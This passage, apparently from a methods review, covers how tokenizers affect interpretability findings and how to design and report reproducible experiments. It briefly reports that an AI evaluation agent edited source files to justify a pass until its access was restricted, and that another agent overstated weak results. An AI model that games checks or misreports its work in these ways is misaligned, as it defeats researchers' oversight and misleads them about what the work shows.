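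GPT-3.5's errors followed the token boundaries. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping digits in threes from the left splits the inputs into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The answer has one more digit than the inputs, so its groups cover different decimal places. When the answer was longer than both inputs, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right. Apart from a few malformed answers, its wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token starts, wrong. Someone looking only at the written numbers could easily mistake this for trouble with a particular decimal place.

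The commas changed both the numbers the models read and the answers they wrote, so the experiment couldn't show whether the change to the input or the change to the output was responsible.

### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to separate the effects of input and output tokenization. The models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and learned addition with sums of up to 999. Their shared vocabulary contained every integer from 0 to 999, so the team could write the inputs and the answer each as digits or as whole numbers without changing the network. They trained all four combinations with ten training seeds and 18 optimizer settings, for a total of 720 models.

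The main experiment wrote every number backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. In the usual order, a model that writes one digit at a time has to start with the hundreds digit, which can depend on a carry from digits it hasn't written yet. For example, the answer to 347 + 261 starts with 6 instead of 5 because the tens add to 10 and carry. In reverse order, the units come first, and each digit depends only on its own decimal place and the places already added.

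With the optimizer setting the team chose for its main comparison, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably whether they read digits or whole numbers, while models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably. The team then took the five most accurate checkpoints of each kind and trained linear probes to recover each digit of the answer from the residual stream at "=".

| Model reads | Model writes | Correct answers, mean of five best checkpoints | Digits that a linear probe recovers at "=" |
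|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, but units less clearly |

The probe results depend on how the output is tokenized. In models that wrote one digit at a time, probe accuracy for the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance in every layer. This fits what Baeumel and colleagues call the minimal computation hypothesis, that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more.

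The accuracy figures fit the output explanation less well. The two kinds of mixed model scored almost the same, although one output digits and the other output whole numbers. Among models that output whole numbers, switching the input from whole numbers to digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. These figures cover only the best checkpoints, and all ten from the mixed models used a learning rate ten times that of the main comparison. The output tokens seem to affect how easily a model learns addition, but the input tokens also affect how well the best models do it.

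Input tokenization mattered even more when the team repeated the experiment with numbers in the usual order. Models that wrote digits now had to look ahead for carries, and probes could partly recover the later digits. Probe accuracy on the second digit of the answer rose from 11% to 29% for models that read digits, and from 12% to 69% for models that read whole numbers. On the third digit, it reached 13% and 56% respectively. Both kinds of model wrote the same tokens, so the gap must come from what they read. One possible reason is that a whole-number token brings all three digits to the "=" position at once, whereas a head that reads digit tokens can take only the ones it needs.

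Real language models use the usual digit order, so the clean result from reversed numbers may not carry over to them. The models studied are also tiny and do only three-digit addition, and the team didn't use ablation to test whether the models rely on the digits that the probes recovered. Later stages of training can reward whole answers instead of single tokens, and models that write out their working can spread a sum over many steps. Baeumel and colleagues don't claim to know how large the effect is in such models.

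The idea may explain the earlier finding in *Convergent Evolution* that models learned periodic representations of numbers when they used three-digit tokens but not when they used six-digit ones. The last three digits of a sum are its remainder after division by 1,000. A model has to compute this remainder if it writes those digits as a separate token, but not if it writes the whole sum as one token.

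### Digit circuits in pretrained models

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, had already looked for digit mechanisms in released models. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which have multi-digit tokens, and Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens. For each decimal place, they selected the feed-forward neurons whose activity best distinguished digit sums, such as 7 + 1 and 3 + 2. They then copied those neurons' activity at the last token from one sum into another.

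For example, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units neurons' activity with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When a swap failed, the model rarely changed the wrong digit. In Llama 3 70B, the swaps worked only 15% to 33.5% of the time.

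In Gemma 2, the hundreds circuit contained 70% to 90% of the neurons in a typical layer. The tens circuit was large for four layers and then shrank drastically, and there was no units circuit. The team measured at "=", where Gemma predicts only the hundreds digit, and suggests that the tens circuit checks for a carry. On that reading, the units circuit is missing because of the position they studied, not because of a gap in Gemma's arithmetic.

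The two papers interpret this result differently. The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* presents digit circuits as independent of tokenization, since both kinds of model have them. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* cites the same work as evidence that models with multi-digit tokens develop three pathways and models with single-digit tokens develop only one. The first claim is true but vague, and the second leaves out the short-lived tens circuit. Neither account can establish that the tokenizer causes the difference, because Gemma 2 also differs from the other models in architecture and training data.

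The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer belonged to at least one digit circuit for addition. In Gemma, swapping the hundreds circuit replaces most of the layer's activity, so its strong effect on the answer is unsurprising, as the team acknowledges. The study left out attention heads, and its main tests used only sums without carries.

### Words and years in pieces

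Changing the tokenizer can change what a test measures, even when the underlying mechanism stays the same. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Annika" into "Ann" and "ika", and "Annette" into "Ann" and "ette". If the right answer is "Annika" and the wrong one is "Annette", the logit difference at the next token subtracts the logit for "Ann" from itself, so it is zero no matter how much more probability the model assigns to the full name "Annika".

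Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing names with different first pieces, or by scoring the whole name as the product of its pieces' probabilities. If the model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.6, and then gives "ika" 0.9 and "ette" 0.05, "Annika" scores 0.54 and "Annette" 0.03. The predictions for the two names first differ at the position of "Ann", one token later than they would with single-token names, so researchers should look there for the heads responsible.

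Appending an answer can also change the tokens of the prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a two-digit number higher than 41. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years into two pairs of digits, but it has a single token for 1700. The token "17" is therefore never followed by "00" in ordinary text, so a low probability for "00" after this prompt is not evidence of how well the model handles numbers.

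A simple check is to tokenize the prompt alone, tokenize the prompt and answer together, and confirm that the second list of tokens starts with the first. The year 1700 fails this check because the prompt's final token, "17", becomes "1700" when the answer is added. The check also catches a common mistake with spaces. Many tokenizers treat "Mary" and " Mary", with a leading space, as different tokens. If the prompt ends with a space, the tokenizer may move that space into the name when the name is added, so it is safer to put the space at the start of the answer instead.

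The year prompts also depend on the tokenizer of the model they were written for. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 1741 into 174 and 1, so the token "17" never begins a four-digit year in text it has tokenized. A model trained on that text gets no practice at completing a year from "17", so failing on a prompt that ends in "17" wouldn't show that the model can't compare years.

### What filtering leaves out

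Researchers usually avoid these problems by keeping only words that are single tokens, as Wang and colleagues did with names. This favors common words, because tokenizers tend to give single tokens to frequent strings. A circuit found with "Mary" and "John" may not handle rarer names, which the model has to assemble from several tokens before it can copy them.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* excludes every year that is a single token, so that the last two digits of each remaining year form their own token. The excluded years are the most frequent ones: multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century. The paper's claim is therefore about how GPT-2 handles less common years. Testing whether the same components handle 1914 or 1945 would require a different prompt design.

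Keeping only names that are single tokens in both tokenizers can also make two models look more alike than they are, because it removes the cases in which the tokenizers differ most. Researchers should report how many candidate names this filter removed and run at least a behavioural test on them, scoring whole words.

### Prompts that slip out of line

Words split into several tokens also disrupt activation patching, which relies on matching positions. If "Annika" replaces "Mary" in the corrupted version of the sentence about Mary and John, the extra token shifts every later token by one position.

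| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | When | Mary | and | John | went |
| Corrupted prompt | When | Ann | ika | and | John |

Patching position 5 now inserts the vector for "John" where the one for "went" belongs. The output may change a lot, but mainly because the model has received the wrong word. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem for prompts that differ by one modifier, where most positions receive a value that belongs to the previous word.

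The simplest remedy is to compare the token counts of the two prompts and discard pairs that differ. Equal counts aren't enough, because the extra token from a name split in two could be offset by a contraction later, so checking that matching words have the same positions is better. When no aligned pair exists, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests adding random noise to the prompt's token vectors instead of swapping words. Noise keeps every position in place but makes the model's input unrealistic.

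*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) aligns prompts by the role of each phrase. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war", and in another prompt it is "Black Plague". The method estimates the effect of every edge at every token, adds up the effects within each phrase, and averages the totals over prompts. "War" and "Black Plague" then count as one position each, even though they have different numbers of tokens.

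Many automatic methods avoid the alignment problem by adding up an edge's effects over all positions, but an edge with an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another then gets a total of zero. Haklay and colleagues measured this on the name task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once with positive and negative effects cancelling across positions and once without. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between different samples of prompts ranked in the same way. Adding up the effects within a phrase would still let effects with opposite signs on "Black" and "Plague" cancel.

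### Attention to part of a word

Splitting a word into tokens also divides its attention among several cells of an attention plot. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to "Ann", 0.25 to "ika" and 0.40 to "John". The brightest cell is "John", but the head gives "Annika" 0.55 in total. Adding the weights of a word's tokens corrects this, but the sum tends to be larger for words with more tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives 0.05 to a one-token name and 0.15 to a three-token name. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how much attention each word would get from such a head.

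The pieces of a name also carry different information. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Ann" can't encode that "ika" follows, so only the last piece can hold the whole name. A head that copies names might attend mainly to "ika", which would look like a meaningless syllable on a plot labelled with tokens. To estimate what the head takes from the name, researchers should add up the pieces' direct contributions, not just their attention weights.

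The tokenizer can also change what a description of a head means. A "previous-token head" usually reads from the previous word in a model that keeps most words whole, but from the previous letter in a model that reads text byte by byte. The two heads would have the same attention pattern but give the rest of the model very different information.

### Comparing models from different families

Released models with different tokenizers usually also differ in training data, size and architecture. Few papers on numerical reasoning mention the tokenizer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann searched four language-processing conference series from 2024 and 2025 for titles about mathematics, numbers or arithmetic, and kept 120 papers that tested language models on such tasks. Of these, 11 (9.2%) mentioned how the models tokenize numbers. Another 83 (69%) compared models with single-digit tokens to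 models with multi-digit tokens without pointing out the difference. Of the rest, 20 used models of only one of these types, and six included models whose tokenizers aren't public.

This survey examines reporting and doesn't show that 83 papers reached wrong conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues stress that the tokenizer's effect could be anywhere from negligible to decisive, and that readers can't tell which. They found the papers by title and classified them by hand. Most of the papers study how well models solve problems, not circuits.

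Even a paper that reports "multi-digit tokens" may not say whether numbers of the same length are split the same way. The survey puts GPT-J in that category along with Llama 3, but Singh and Strouse list GPT-J among the models whose number tokens depend on how often each string appeared in the tokenizer's training text. With such a tokenizer, 710 may be one token and 711 two. A test on three-digit sums would then mix one-step and two-step answers within a single model.

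To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that are otherwise the same. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 widely used tokenizers, whose vocabularies range from 259 tokens to over 256,000. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The models share an architecture, a mixture of training data and initial weights, including the initial vector for any token that two vocabularies have in common.

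The models unavoidably differ in more than their tokenizers. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 GB of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 GB for Gemma 2's. Training them all on the same text would have given them different numbers of training steps instead. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four extra models that way and found that the amount of text affected ordinary accuracy but didn't explain the differences in robustness. The tokenizers also differ in several ways, so comparing the models can't show which feature of a tokenizer causes an effect.

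The tests measured how much accuracy fell when the team added spelling mistakes, unusual characters and other changes to simple questions. The average relative drop ranged from 17% to 27%. The questions came in five languages, yet the most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens that its developer built from English text. Model size made little difference. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the drop was 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% at seven billion.

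In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. Their main measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so a lower score means better prediction. They retrained models for five of the tokenizers with new seeds to estimate how much scores vary by chance. In all 31 languages, the scores varied more between tokenizers than between seeds. The best tokenizer depended on the language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

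Bits per byte isn't as neutral between tokenizers as many researchers assume. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that it is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model that gives every token the same probability needs 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024 and 16 bits with a vocabulary of 65,536. Suppose, for illustration, that tokens average two bytes in the small vocabulary and four in the large one. The models then score 5 and 4 bits per byte, so the second looks better although neither has learned anything. With a standard type of tokenizer on English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

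Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined an earlier set of models, trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. Bits per byte hardly predicted how well these models did on four benchmarks, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30. This makes the differences between the 54 tokenizers harder to interpret but doesn't eliminate them. Meister and colleagues also tested grammatical judgments, which don't rely on bits per byte. Accuracy varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in 21 of 24 languages.

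All of this research measures behaviour or loss. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of circuits in models that differ only in their tokenizer. The closest work is the experiment with small addition models, which used probes. We therefore still don't know whether changing the tokenizer of a billion-parameter model would change its circuit for the name task more than changing the training seed would.

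The TokSuite models would be a reasonable place to start, but they share their initial weights, which could make their circuits more alike than those of independently trained models. A shared seed probably had this effect on the Gemma 2 autoencoders. The byte-level model also has no single-token names, so the usual name prompts would work for at most 13 of the 14 models.

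## How to design and report a reproducible interpretability experiment

Researchers should decide how general their claim is before they decide what to repeat. A claim that head 9.9 copies names in OpenAI's release of GPT-2 small only needs tests on that model, but a claim that transformers in general copy names with a few dedicated heads needs tests on more than one model.

### Matching the replication to the claim

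| What researchers repeat | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| The same code on the same data | The published numbers come from the computation described |
| The analysis, on new prompts | The model handles the task this way, not only the original sentences |
| The training of the sparse autoencoder, with a new seed | The features aren't products of one dictionary |
| The training of the model, with a new seed | This architecture and training procedure tend to produce the mechanism |
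| The analysis, on a model with another tokenizer or from another family | The finding is general, at least across the models tested |

Passing the test in one row doesn't make up for skipping the test in another. For example, code that zeroes a slice of activations after the output matrix instead of before it will make the same mistake in every model, so two models could give matching results only because of the bug.

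The rows also differ greatly in how much work they take. It makes sense to start at the top and stop when the finding fails, since a head that copies names only in the original 15 templates isn't worth looking for in models trained with ten different seeds.

### What happens when someone reruns the code

Even the easiest replications often run into problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns interpretability research and grades it against a checklist. The paper tests it on 30 projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents. Ten of those replicated known results and ten investigated open questions. The other ten projects were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

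Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In 80%, the main results lacked adequate error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. This was true of all 20 AI-generated projects but only four of the ten human ones.

The reproducibility checks cover every block of code, and a block fails if it crashes, repeats another block or contributes nothing to the goal. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten results are wrong. MechEvalAgent graded each project three times, and a fault in any one run counted as a failure. It also agreed with human judges on what counts as repetition in only 30% to 40% of projects.

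Some individual cases are more worrying. One AI-generated project reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's logits and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72, outside the permitted 5% deviation. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The higher figure was better for the project, but readers couldn't have known what the published number measured. A human-written repository had no code for two of the analyses in its paper.

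Three members of the team graded the same projects by hand, one person per project, taking 2.2 hours on average. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more that the graders had missed. When it couldn't run the code, its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45%. It also missed a case in which the reported effect of a neuron came from a single task instead of the average over all tasks. In early trials it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access. A tool like this can find broken code with little human effort, but someone still has to check whether the numbers support the conclusion.

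Its test of generality is also lenient. A finding passes if it holds for at least one example in a new model, and the system may try up to three alternative models or datasets.

Rerunning code can't show that the experiment was unsuitable. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which AI systems receive only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers and have to design their own experiments. The grading covers whether the systems kept training and test data separate, and whether they intervened in the model when the claim was causal.

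### Practising where the answer is known

Researchers can also test a procedure on a model whose mechanism they already know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses circuits from earlier research as the reference for four tasks, including the name task. Its other tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of transformers built to carry out known computations.

InterpBench's models have known circuits, so researchers can check a method's results more reliably, but these models may be easier to analyse than ones trained on ordinary text. Circuits from earlier research come from more realistic models, but they are a less certain standard for checking results. The name task, for example, has more than one faithful circuit, so a result that differs from Wang and colleagues' 26 heads isn't necessarily wrong.

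*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists benchmarks for other kinds of claim: MIB for circuits and causal variables, RAVEL for locating the features of a given concept, and SAEBench for sparse autoencoders.

Well-known circuits are less useful for testing AI agents, which may remember the published answer. In one of Bai and colleagues' projects, an agent replicating the name circuit concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The team suspects the agent was repeating what it had learned in training.

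In a study of name copying, a sound procedure should accept GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads, the positive control, and reject its Negative Name Mover Heads, the negative control.

### A study plan for one head

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates attention as failing on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. The rating is a brief judgement about a whole family of methods, not a measurement. A hypothesis based on attention can be falsifiable if researchers state in advance what would refute it.

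Suppose a group wants to show that one head in Pythia-160M copies the name into the answer. The model has 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, and ten public training runs. Some numbers in the plan below come from published studies. The rest are judgements, which the group should set before seeing the results they apply to.

The group first confirms that the model usually prefers the right name. Then, using 100 discovery prompts, it ranks the heads by how much attention they give that name from the final position. The standard deviation of an attention weight can't exceed 0.5, so the standard error over 100 independent prompts can't exceed about 0.05. The right name should come first in half the prompts and second in the other half. If the top-ranked head attends to whichever name comes first, the hypothesis fails.

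On the same prompts, the group calculates the head's direct contribution to the logit difference from each source position. The claim fails if the total is negative or if most of it comes from positions other than the name. If it fails, the group may try the next head in the ranking, but it should stop after five and report how many it tried.

Before measuring an intervention's effect, the group checks the code on ten prompts. Replacing the head's output with an identical copy must leave the logits unchanged. The code must also pass tests like Huang's, which confirm that it changes only the chosen head and has no effect once switched off. Ten prompts are enough because the results have to be exact. If any check fails, the group can't use the code to test the claim.

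In the main test, the group takes the head's output from "When Anna and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and inserts it into the run on the sentence about Mary. If the head copies names, the logit of "Anna" should rise relative to that of a name in neither sentence, such as "Paul". Removing the head couldn't establish that it copies names, because removal would also lower Mary's logit if the head only signalled that the first name was the answer and another head did the copying.

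Each test prompt gets replacements from three different sentences, and the group averages the three results before doing any statistics, because counting them separately would make 400 prompts look like 1,200 independent measurements. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* treats its replacements the same way.

The metric is the change in the logit of "Anna" minus the change in the logit of "Paul". Unlike accuracy, it can register a small change. The group sets 0.2 as the smallest effect worth reporting. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of "Anna" over "Paul" by about 1.22. If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 0.2, the claim fails. If the interval includes 0.2, the result is inconclusive.

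The group needs new prompts for this test, because it chose the head for doing well on the discovery prompts. For a confidence interval that extends w on either side of the estimate, the number of independent prompts is roughly

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / w)²

If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 in a pilot on the discovery prompts, an interval of ±0.1 requires about 400 prompts. That is more than the 100 held-out prompts in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, but each prompt takes only a fraction of a second to run.

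But prompts from the same template aren't independent. If each template has m prompts and their effects have a correlation of ρ, n prompts carry only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, 400 prompts from 15 templates are equivalent to about 112 independent prompts, while 400 from 40 templates are equivalent to about 211. The group should write 40 new templates and make ten prompts from each, then use the results to check the interval's actual width.

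The bootstrap should resample whole templates for the same reason. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, uses 5,000 resamples. More resamples would make the ends of the interval more precise but wouldn't add information about the head.

The model has only 144 heads, so the group can run the same test on all the others instead of drawing random controls. The 11 other heads in the same layer are the closest match, but comparing against them alone can't give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Comparing against the whole model can give one as low as 1/144, or 0.007. The head doesn't have to rank first, because other heads may copy names too. But if it ranks outside the top 14, or below the median of its own layer, its effect is too ordinary to support the claim.

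An ablation on the same 400 prompts tests the stronger claim that the model needs this head. If removing the head has little effect, that claim fails, but the head may still copy names in the intact model, with other heads compensating when it is removed.

The group then repeats the main test under all eight combinations of three choices: whether replacements come from the same template or a different one, whether the test measures logits or log-probabilities, and whether later layers can change or are held fixed. Eight combinations are few enough to report in full, unlike the thousands in Mahale's grid. If the effect disappears or reverses in more than one of them, the group should drop the general claim and name the settings under which the effect holds.

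The group next tests the nine other training runs of Pythia-160M, applying its selection rule afresh to each because head numbers don't correspond across runs. If all nine runs produce a head that passes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs that would do so is 66% to 100%. With three successes out of three, the interval would start at 29%. If four or fewer of the nine succeed, the group should give up the claim that this architecture usually develops such a head, though the finding about the original run would still stand.

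Finally, the group picks two TokSuite models with different tokenizers. It tests both on the same 400 prompts, first with names that are single tokens for both models, then with names that one of them splits. A failure under the second tokenizer counts only if the first model passes. Such a failure would show that the finding isn't general, but it wouldn't prove that the tokenizer caused the failure, because each tokenizer has only one training run at this size.

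### What pre-registration can prevent

A plan like this gives little protection if the group can change it after seeing the results. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the researchers wrote a short document for each model before computing any results on held-out data. Each document specified the data split, the layers to test, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each prediction. They saved the documents in Git, which records changes to files, and later reported both failures and successes.

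*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also has a category for predictions that couldn't be scored because the measurement or intervention failed a validity check. This category would suit a training run whose model can't do the name task at all. The researchers had agreed on seven results that would count against their hypotheses, and two of them occurred. They also trained models with three more seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.

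Pre-registration makes it harder for researchers to choose the metric, threshold or subset of prompts that gives the answer they want. If the plan had required the whole dataset, the undisclosed choice of 20 examples would have been a visible departure from it. But someone has to compare the plan with the code, and Bai and colleagues found mismatches between the two in 23.3% of their projects.

The dates of predictions can also be a weak point. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) acknowledges that its timestamps come from the researchers' own file and can't be certified externally. The researchers also wrote later predictions after seeing earlier results, which is legitimate as long as they disclose it. An outside registry can certify the dates. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which isn't an interpretability study, used the Open Science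 Framework for this. But even a certified date doesn't prove that nobody had already looked at the data.

A registered plan can still contain faulty code, unsuitable prompts or a pass mark that almost any head would meet, and it can't make a narrow result general. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* pre-registered a set of interventions and repeated many of them on a second collection of texts. A finding about line breaks held only for the first collection.

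Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses its pre-registration didn't cover, along with a problem the researchers found by accident.

### Putting a number on stability

Barez and colleagues propose three measures of stability. The first is cross-seed agreement, the average similarity between the features or circuits found under each pair of seeds. Ten seeds give 45 pairs but only ten independent runs, so a confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent would be too narrow.

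The second measures sensitivity to the settings of the analysis:

sensitivity = (largest result − smallest result) / mean result

If three settings give effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the sensitivity (the range divided by the mean) is 1. Adding settings can widen the range but never narrow it, so results tend to look less stable in studies that test more settings. The measure also becomes meaningless when positive and negative effects average out to nearly zero. Reporting all the results in a table avoids both problems.

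The third, paraphrase consistency, compares the effect of an intervention across rewordings of the same prompt:

consistency = 1 − variance of the effects / mean of the squared effects

The effects 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same average as −0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, but the first set has a consistency of 0.97 and the second 0.43. However, a head that changes the logit difference by only 0.001 on every paraphrase scores 1, as does a head that always lowers it by the same amount. The score is therefore useful only when reported with the size and direction of the effect.

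The review recommends reporting stability along with measures of causal effect, completeness and how well people understand the explanation. It acknowledges that thresholds may have little theoretical basis, a caveat that also applies to Méloux and colleagues' tentative minimum of 0.8 for circuit overlap.

### What it costs, and what to claim with one model

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of each model in their main suite because training several would have been "ruinously expensive". They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

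Most of that would have gone on the largest models. Training one model at each of the eight sizes took 136,070 A100 GPU-hours, over half of them for the 12-billion-parameter model. If the estimate covers 25 such sets, it works out to about $2.94 per GPU-hour. At that price, one more run costs about $3,000 for Pythia-160M, $7,500 for Pythia-410M and $213,000 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Researchers who work with small models don't have to train repeated runs themselves, because others have released theirs. PolyPythias includes 154 checkpoints of each run. Van der Wal and colleagues also list 25 copies of BERT-base and ten training runs of GPT-2, at 124 and 355 million parameters. The smaller GPT-2 runs have the same architecture as GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues studied, so researchers can look for name-copying heads in them. The list also includes ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter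 model, but its developers hadn't released them.

Analysing these models is cheap. Running the main test under every setting on all ten runs of Pythia-160M takes at most 14 million passes through the model on sentences of about 15 tokens, or roughly 210 million tokens. Training the model once took 300 billion tokens and 1,030 GPU-hours, so the analysis would need less than one GPU-hour at the same speed. Even if research code ran a hundred times slower, the analysis would cost about $200.

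Most large models have only one training run to study. Researchers can still vary the prompts, the settings and the dictionary seed, but they should name the model and limit their claim to it, for example, "in this release of Llama 3 8B, these heads copy names". Several checkpoints from one run don't count as several seeds, because they share initial weights and most of their training.

Smaller models from the same family, trained with several seeds, can indicate whether a type of finding tends to survive retraining, but they can't confirm that it would in the large model. If the finding also holds in a model from another family, that can be better evidence that it generalizes. If it doesn't, the cause could be the architecture, the training data, the tokenizer or the seed.

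### What to report

A model's name may not be enough to identify its weights. Biderman and colleagues renamed the Pythia models in January 2023, when "350M" became "410M", and on 31 March they replaced the first public version with retrained models. Someone who reruns an old script today could therefore load different weights without noticing. The survey of research on numerical reasoning found that papers often omit the tokenizer too.

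*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes stating every claim in a file that software can check, as a set of components, connections, interventions and numerical results. The following details would fit in such a file or on one appendix page.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Exact version or commit of the weights, and the training checkpoint |
| Tokenizer | Name and version, any tokens added at the start, and how it splits the names or numbers tested |
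| Seeds | Training, dictionary and sampling seeds separately, with what each controls and how many the researchers tried |
| Prompt filters | Templates, selection rules, and how many candidates each rule removed |
| Intervention point | Layer, head, token position, whether before or after the output matrix, and the source of the replacement value |
| Metric | Formula, the tokens compared, which metric decides the claim, and how the interval handles related prompts |
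| Exclusions | Every prompt, head, setting or training run left out, with the reason and whether the rule predates the results |
| Code versions | Commit of the analysis code, versions of the main libraries, numerical precision and hardware |
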